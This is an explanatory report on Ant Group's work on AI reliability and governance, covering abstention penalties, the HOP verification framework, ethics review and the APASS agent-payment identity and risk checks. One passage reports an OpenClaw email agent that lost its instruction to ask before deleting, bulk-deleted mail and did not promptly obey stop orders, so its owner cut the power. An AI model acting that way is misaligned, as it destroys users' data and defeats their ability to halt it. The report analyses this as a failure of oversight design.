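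Simple arithmetic shows why this could work. Suppose a correct answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns none. If a wrong answer carries no penalty, the model should always guess. If it loses c points, a guess with probability p of being right earns p − c(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). A penalty of four points makes guessing worthwhile only above 80% confidence, and a penalty of 99 points only above 99%. The penalty works only if the model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. A model that declines more often may also answer fewer questions correctly, as Lingyao acknowledged. Ant has not said what penalties it used or how often the finished model declines.

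There is less evidence for Ling-3.0-flash-Fin than for Agentar. In its announcement, Ant lists tests of financial search, spreadsheets and banking tasks and calls the results "competitive", but gives no scores and names no competitors. One of the tests, FinFIRST, is Ant's own, though investment bankers at China International Capital Corporation (CICC) helped develop it. It has 123 research tasks, averaging 100 points each, and 701 marking criteria, which cover the research process as well as the final answer. This is better than checking only the answer, since a model can reach the right figure from the wrong source, but a model could still score 90 on every task while making a serious error in every report.

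Ant Group says on the model's download page, *Ling-3.0-flash-Fin*, that the model needs further validation on long, complex work and that professionals must review its key assumptions, valuations and investment conclusions.

### The 99% standard

Xi Ting told 智东西 that the Ling team's next target is the success rate for whole tasks, which can take dozens of steps. Wei Tao (韦韬), Ant's chief technology security officer, puts the minimum for automation at 99% and says that large models usually reach 70–85% on simple tasks.

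The gap is wider than it looks because errors accumulate. If a task has ten steps with the same chance of success, and failures are independent, the chance of finishing without an error is the single-step rate raised to the tenth power. The whole task succeeds about 90% of the time at 99% per step, about 60% at 95%, and about 20% at 85%. For the whole task to succeed 99% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.9% of the time.

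Real failures are rarely independent. If a badly scanned contract causes trouble at every step, the failures fall on the same few tasks and the overall success rate is higher than calculated. In the extreme case, where 15% of tasks fail at every step and the rest at none, a model with 85% accuracy per step completes 85% of tasks, which is still far below Wei's minimum.

Wei doesn't expect better models alone to close the gap. In a 2026 interview with 数据猿, *专访蚂蚁集团韦韬:企业AI转型的核心战场在数据*, he said that professional fields need a trustworthy expert more than they need a good student who scores 90. He compared this to engineering, where fallible people have built reliable systems by using standard procedures and checklists.

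### Checks between steps

High-Order Program (HOP) is Ant's attempt to do the same for models and, like gVisor, it puts the safeguard outside the component that may fail. Ant's secure-computing business 蚂蚁密算, which Wei chairs, released it as open-source software on 27 July 2025 (李, 2025, *【2025WAIC】蚂蚁密算开源高阶程序HOP框架 探索大模型可靠应用*). An expert in the field first writes down the procedure, using only sequences, branches and loops. No instruction can jump to another part of the procedure, so the model cannot skip a check. Ordinary code carries out the fixed rules, and the model handles only the steps that need interpretation. The software checks important results before the next step uses them, to keep one hallucination from spreading.

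In a loan application, for example, a model might read the applicant's income from a letter. Code could then compare the figure with bank records, send the letter back to the model if the two disagree, and calculate the repayments itself. (This example is invented.)

The benefit depends on how many errors the checks catch. Suppose each of ten steps succeeds 85% of the time, a check catches 90% of the errors, and the model gets one more independent attempt after each caught error. The success rate then rises to about 96% per step, and from 20% to about 70% for the whole task. With unlimited attempts, the whole-task rate reaches only about 84%, because the check still misses one error in ten. Reaching 99% would require a check that catches about 99.4% of errors, even with unlimited attempts. Code can probably do that for a repayment schedule, which can be compared with a correct answer, but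 it is much harder to do for a judgement about whether a fund suits a customer.

Ant's published results don't yet show that HOP reaches Wei's standard. 李 reported that HOP had significantly improved reliability and speed in early use in financial risk control, detecting network intrusions and finding duplicate medical charges. In risk control, it reportedly shortened model-building time while keeping accuracy high. 李 gave no error rates or times from before or after HOP's introduction for any of these uses. Alipay's security engineers combine HOP with large models to look for software vulnerabilities, where reliability of nearly 99% "remains a goal", according to besthub.dev's *How Alipay Uses AI to Revolutionize Its Application Security Lifecycle*.

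Wei told 数据猿 that companies should run the AI alongside their existing systems until they have enough data to verify its reliability, which would provide the missing figures. A simple process would not need an especially long trial, because about 300 representative cases in a row without a failure would give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

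## Ethics review and accountability for AI agents

Even when a process meets Wei Tao's 99% standard, someone has to decide whether Ant should offer it, and someone has to answer for the remaining 1%. Ant's ethics committees and Chinese regulators share the decision about what to offer. To help with accountability, Ant launched APASS in September 2026, a system that checks AI agents as they make payments and keeps evidence of what they did.

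### Ant's ethics bodies

The published account of He Zhengyu's March 2024 speech doesn't mention who carries out the technology ethics review he described. Ant had at least two relevant bodies by then, a technology ethics committee (科技伦理委员会) and a technology ethics advisory committee (科技伦理顾问委员会). Both appear in 阿思達克's *螞蟻集團:大模型團隊將投入近20%人力建設科技倫理*, a short news item on the advisory committee's 2023 meeting. The item doesn't give founding dates or members for either committee, and it is unknown whether He Zhengyu sits on one. It quotes one executive, Ni Xingjun (倪行軍), a senior vice-president who chaired Ant's technology strategy committee.

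Ni said almost 20% of Ant's large-model technical staff worked on ethics. He described their work as building ways to assess risks and defend against them, so the figure probably includes security engineers whom Ant would have needed anyway. It shows how much effort Ant put into this work, but not whether anyone can stop a product.

China's general measures on technology ethics review (科技伦理审查办法), in force since December 2023, allow a review committee to reject a project or send it back for changes. If Ant's ethics committee is the one those measures require, it should be able to veto at least research projects. There is no public example of Ant dropping a product on ethical grounds.

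Ant Group (2024) also gave its senior managers a financial reason to take risk seriously by linking their pay to the company's risk management. The strength of that incentive depends on how much of their pay is involved, and Ant's announcement gives no figure. A board of nine, most of them independent directors, oversees the managers. Ant renewed the board in June 2026, and the AI scholar Zhang Hongjiang (张宏江) kept his seat, according to TMTPost's *白重恩、何小鹏、曾顺福出任蚂蚁集团独董* (2026).

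He Zhengyu's only recorded remark on the ethics of AI is from October 2025, when he called AGI a public good. There is no record of him discussing how an ethics committee should work.

### What Chinese rules require

In September 2023, Ant presented two financial assistants, Zhixiaobao 2.0 for consumers and Zhixiaozhu 1.0 for finance professionals. The consumer version needed a thorough security assessment before release, while tools for institutions faced less strict rules, according to Dao Insights' *Ant Group unveils AI finance model at Bund conference*.

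The difference comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法), in force since 15 August 2023, which apply to services for the public in mainland China. Article 17 requires a security assessment for services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, and their providers must also file details of their algorithms with the authorities. Regulating services according to whether the public uses them suits chatbots better than finance, because a tool that only fund managers use can still lose a great deal of the public's money.

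China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and other agencies drafted newer rules specifically for AI ethics review, the *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated. The draft requires organisations that create AI models and systems to set up an ethics review committee or hire an outside one. CSET says the committee's task is to confirm that the technology doesn't endanger human lives or undermine the social order led by the Communist Party. The government issued a final trial version in April 2026.

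An in-house committee can see how a product works, but its members may depend on the company whose product they are judging. An outside committee is less dependent on the company, though it needs the company's cooperation to learn how the product works.

### Li Zhenhua's scheme

A committee also needs standards to judge by. Li Zhenhua (李振华), the head of Ant's research institute, outlined some at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026, according to Caixin's *蚂蚁集团研究院院长李振华：让AI模型对齐人类价值伦理* (2026). Li thinks the fundamental question of AI governance is which values to choose and how to align AI with them. He would start with value principles, derive general rules from them and then write specific rules for each use. Developers would test and improve their products' safety, professional quality and human care.

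Li's example was health care, but the scheme can easily be tried on finance. Suppose the principle is that a customer's interests come before sales. A general rule might forbid a model from hiding costs, and a specific rule for investment advice might require it to state every fund's fee and recommend only funds that match the customer's risk tolerance. A computer can test the specific rule, but a model could obey it and still always recommend the most expensive suitable fund, which violates the principle. Someone therefore also has to judge the answers against the principles, which is slower and more open to dispute.

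Several of the medical risks Li described have close equivalents in finance. He worried that doctors who rely on AI may lose their skills, and the same could happen to a loan officer who has approved a model's suggestions for years. He also warned that unbalanced training data could make a model less accurate on rare diseases. A lending model could similarly be less accurate for borrowers with unusual incomes or short credit histories, because a lender has few past cases like theirs.

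Ant's health business uses a version of this scheme. 赵广立 (2026) reports in *蚂蚁集团周志峰：阿福探索“AI回复+医生把关”* that Zhou Zhifeng (周志峰), a senior vice-president, described it at Wuzhen on 4 November 2026. The values at the top include putting life first and respecting users' autonomy. Below them are medical rules, then general controls on models, agents and data, and finally the staff and organisation needed to apply them. Users of Afu (阿福), Ant's health assistant, can ask a doctor to review an answer, and the doctor can approve, correct or add to it.

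This is the clearest case of human oversight in any of Ant's AI products, but it would be expensive to use widely. Zhang reported that Afu handles almost 20 million health consultations a day. If users asked for a review of 1% of them and each review took five minutes, Ant would need about 2,100 doctors working eight-hour days. The review also depends on the user suspecting that something is wrong. Zhou suggested that doctors could eventually supervise the AI as it works on some low-risk, clearly defined tasks, able to take over at any time.

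No comparable scheme is publicly known for Ant's financial products. A financial version could automatically require review of loans or transfers above a certain sum, since their size is known in advance, while the seriousness of a symptom often isn't.

### One payment through APASS

Ant launched APASS on 11 September 2026 at the Inclusion Conference in Shanghai. It combines an identity service with a risk-control service and is based on "Know Your Agent" (KYA), an analogue of banks' "know your customer" checks on people, according to 财经网's *蚂蚁集团发布APASS，为智能体交易提供身份与风控服务* (2026).

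Its main public advocate has been Chen Liang (陈亮), the CTO of Ant's security division. He is almost certainly not the Chen Liang who was Ant's marketing chief until November, although IT之家's *蚂蚁集团副总裁陈亮：智能体越强，信任风险越不容忽视* (2026), a report on a July talk by the security CTO, gave him the marketing chief's biography. The marketing chief was a former newspaper reporter with a degree in Chinese who had run Ant's brand and public relations since 2008 and held the higher rank of senior vice-president, according to 凤凰网's *陈亮卸任蚂蚁集团首席市场官，转任蚂蚁集团资深顾问* (2026). The July talk was about building security into the operating systems that agents run on. This is close to He Zhengyu's argument about infrastructure, though Chen spoke for himself.

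Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a hotel for a business trip, at no more than 600 yuan a night and with free cancellation. The details are invented, but Ant also used a business trip in its demonstration at China's cybersecurity week that month, which 中金在线 (2026) covered in *AI上岗先验身份，办事不能越界*. The steps below follow 崔爽's (2026) description in *当智能体自主行动，信任机制怎么建* and Chen's remarks to 财经网.

APASS first establishes what the agent is by checking its fixed identity, its state while running, and the identity of the person or company responsible for it. It checks the running state because an attacker might alter an agent after it has registered. APASS repeats its checks during the task.

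It then has to connect the agent to the user it represents. The hotel may have its own agent, and a booking platform may add a third. Each agent has to pass on reliable information about who the user is, what they want and what they have allowed, or the last agent in the chain will be acting on unverified claims. Ant has a connection technology called ASL for this purpose.

The user's permission limits what the agent may do. Chen compared agent payments with ordinary automatic payments, such as a monthly phone bill, and pointed out that an agent has broader authority and may pay when the user is absent. The user has already chosen the phone company, but the hotel agent chooses whom to pay, so a limit on the amount can't prevent it from choosing badly.

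Matching the payment to the user's intent is the hardest part. Suppose a user asks for a hotel room under 600 yuan that can be cancelled, and the agent books one for 580 yuan that can't. The agent's identity is genuine and the price is within the limit, but the booking is still wrong. APASS looks for departures from the user's intent during the transaction, but it would need the original request to catch this one. If the agent had shortened the request to "hotel under 600 yuan" and APASS checked the booking against that version, it would find no mismatch.

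Agents can lose instructions during long tasks. Fu Shan (傅山), a security specialist at CAICT, told 崔爽 about a case from February 2026. A company executive had connected the agent program OpenClaw to a personal mailbox and told it to ask before deleting or archiving anything. During a long task, the agent compressed its record of the conversation and lost that instruction. It began deleting emails in bulk and didn't respond promptly to repeated orders to stop, so the executive had to shut down the computer.

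Fu blamed the agent's lack of a separate, verifiable identity. A separate identity would have let the email service treat the agent differently from its owner, but saving the emails would also have required a rule, stored outside the agent, that barred it from deleting anything without confirmation. A payment system can easily store a spending limit this way, but it is much harder to store rules for everything a traveller might want from a hotel.

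After the payment, APASS keeps key evidence for audits and tracing responsibility. To settle a dispute about the hotel, the evidence would have to include the original request, the permission, the offer the agent saw and the final booking.

Ant is also helping to write two industry standards proposed by the Cyber Security Association of China. Under one, an agent would have permissions only while a task needs them. The other covers detecting and handling risks while the agent is working. Such standards are voluntary in China, though a large payment company can make them a condition of doing business.

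### Adoption

According to 财经网, APASS had connected more than 1 million agents from 442 providers at its launch, and 110,000 of those agents (at most 11%) had been activated. Providers averaged more than 2,200 agents each, so some probably register very large numbers at once, perhaps one for each shop that uses their software.

None of these figures shows how many payments APASS has checked, how many it has stopped or how often those stops were mistaken. Alipay's 300 million AI payments came before the launch, so they can't be counted as payments APASS checked.

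Chen argued that users and merchants won't hand real tasks to agents until they trust them. Ant's chief executive, Han Xinyi (韩歆毅), admitted that adoption was much slower than people had expected in 2026, but gave a different reason. According to 张, he said that users find few good services from merchants, and merchants see too few users to justify building them. Both explanations could be right, but if Han's is the more important one, better security checks alone will not bring many more users.

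Payment networks outside China will decide for themselves which agents to accept. Ant International, Ant's overseas affiliate, began working with Mastercard and Visa in September on shared principles for identifying agents, but each network will keep its own checks (Ant International, 2026). An agent could therefore pass one network's checks and fail another's.

### Who pays for a mistake

Ant has no known general answer to who bears the loss when an authorised agent makes a mistake. Chen listed assigning responsibility among the problems the industry has to solve, and said no company could build the security infrastructure for agents alone. In April, Yan Ying, the CTO of Ant's business-technology arm, had already listed accountability among the basic weaknesses of the agent economy, according to Ant Digital Technologies' *The Agent Economy's Four Fault Lines Demand a Ground-Up Infrastructure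 Redesign* (2026).

APASS should make some disputes easier to settle. If the user's agent paid 900 yuan when the limit was 600, the record would show that it exceeded its authority, and the user would have a strong case against the agent's provider. If the hotel's agent promised free cancellation and the hotel then refused it, the same record would be evidence that the hotel was at fault.

Responsibility for the 580-yuan room is harder to assign. The user authorised the agent to book a hotel, the agent's provider may argue that the request was unclear, and the hotel supplied exactly what the agent ordered. Ant may share the blame because its system failed to notice the mismatch. Ant's position would be awkward because it would hold the evidence in a dispute about its own performance. Users would be better protected if they could obtain the full record and take it to an independent body.

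Compensating customers for ordinary mistakes would probably be cheap. If one payment in 10,000 went wrong and cost 100 yuan on average, covering every loss would cost 0.01 yuan per payment, or 3 million yuan for all 300 million. Ant would also have to handle customers who regret a purchase and blame the agent, which is another reason to keep the original request.

A single fault that affects many users would be harder to cover. If a bad update caused a popular assistant to make the same 100-yuan mistake for a million people, the losses would reach 100 million yuan, which a small developer might be unable to pay. Even if APASS correctly identified that developer, the users would not be fully compensated unless Ant, an insurer or someone else had agreed beforehand to cover the loss.
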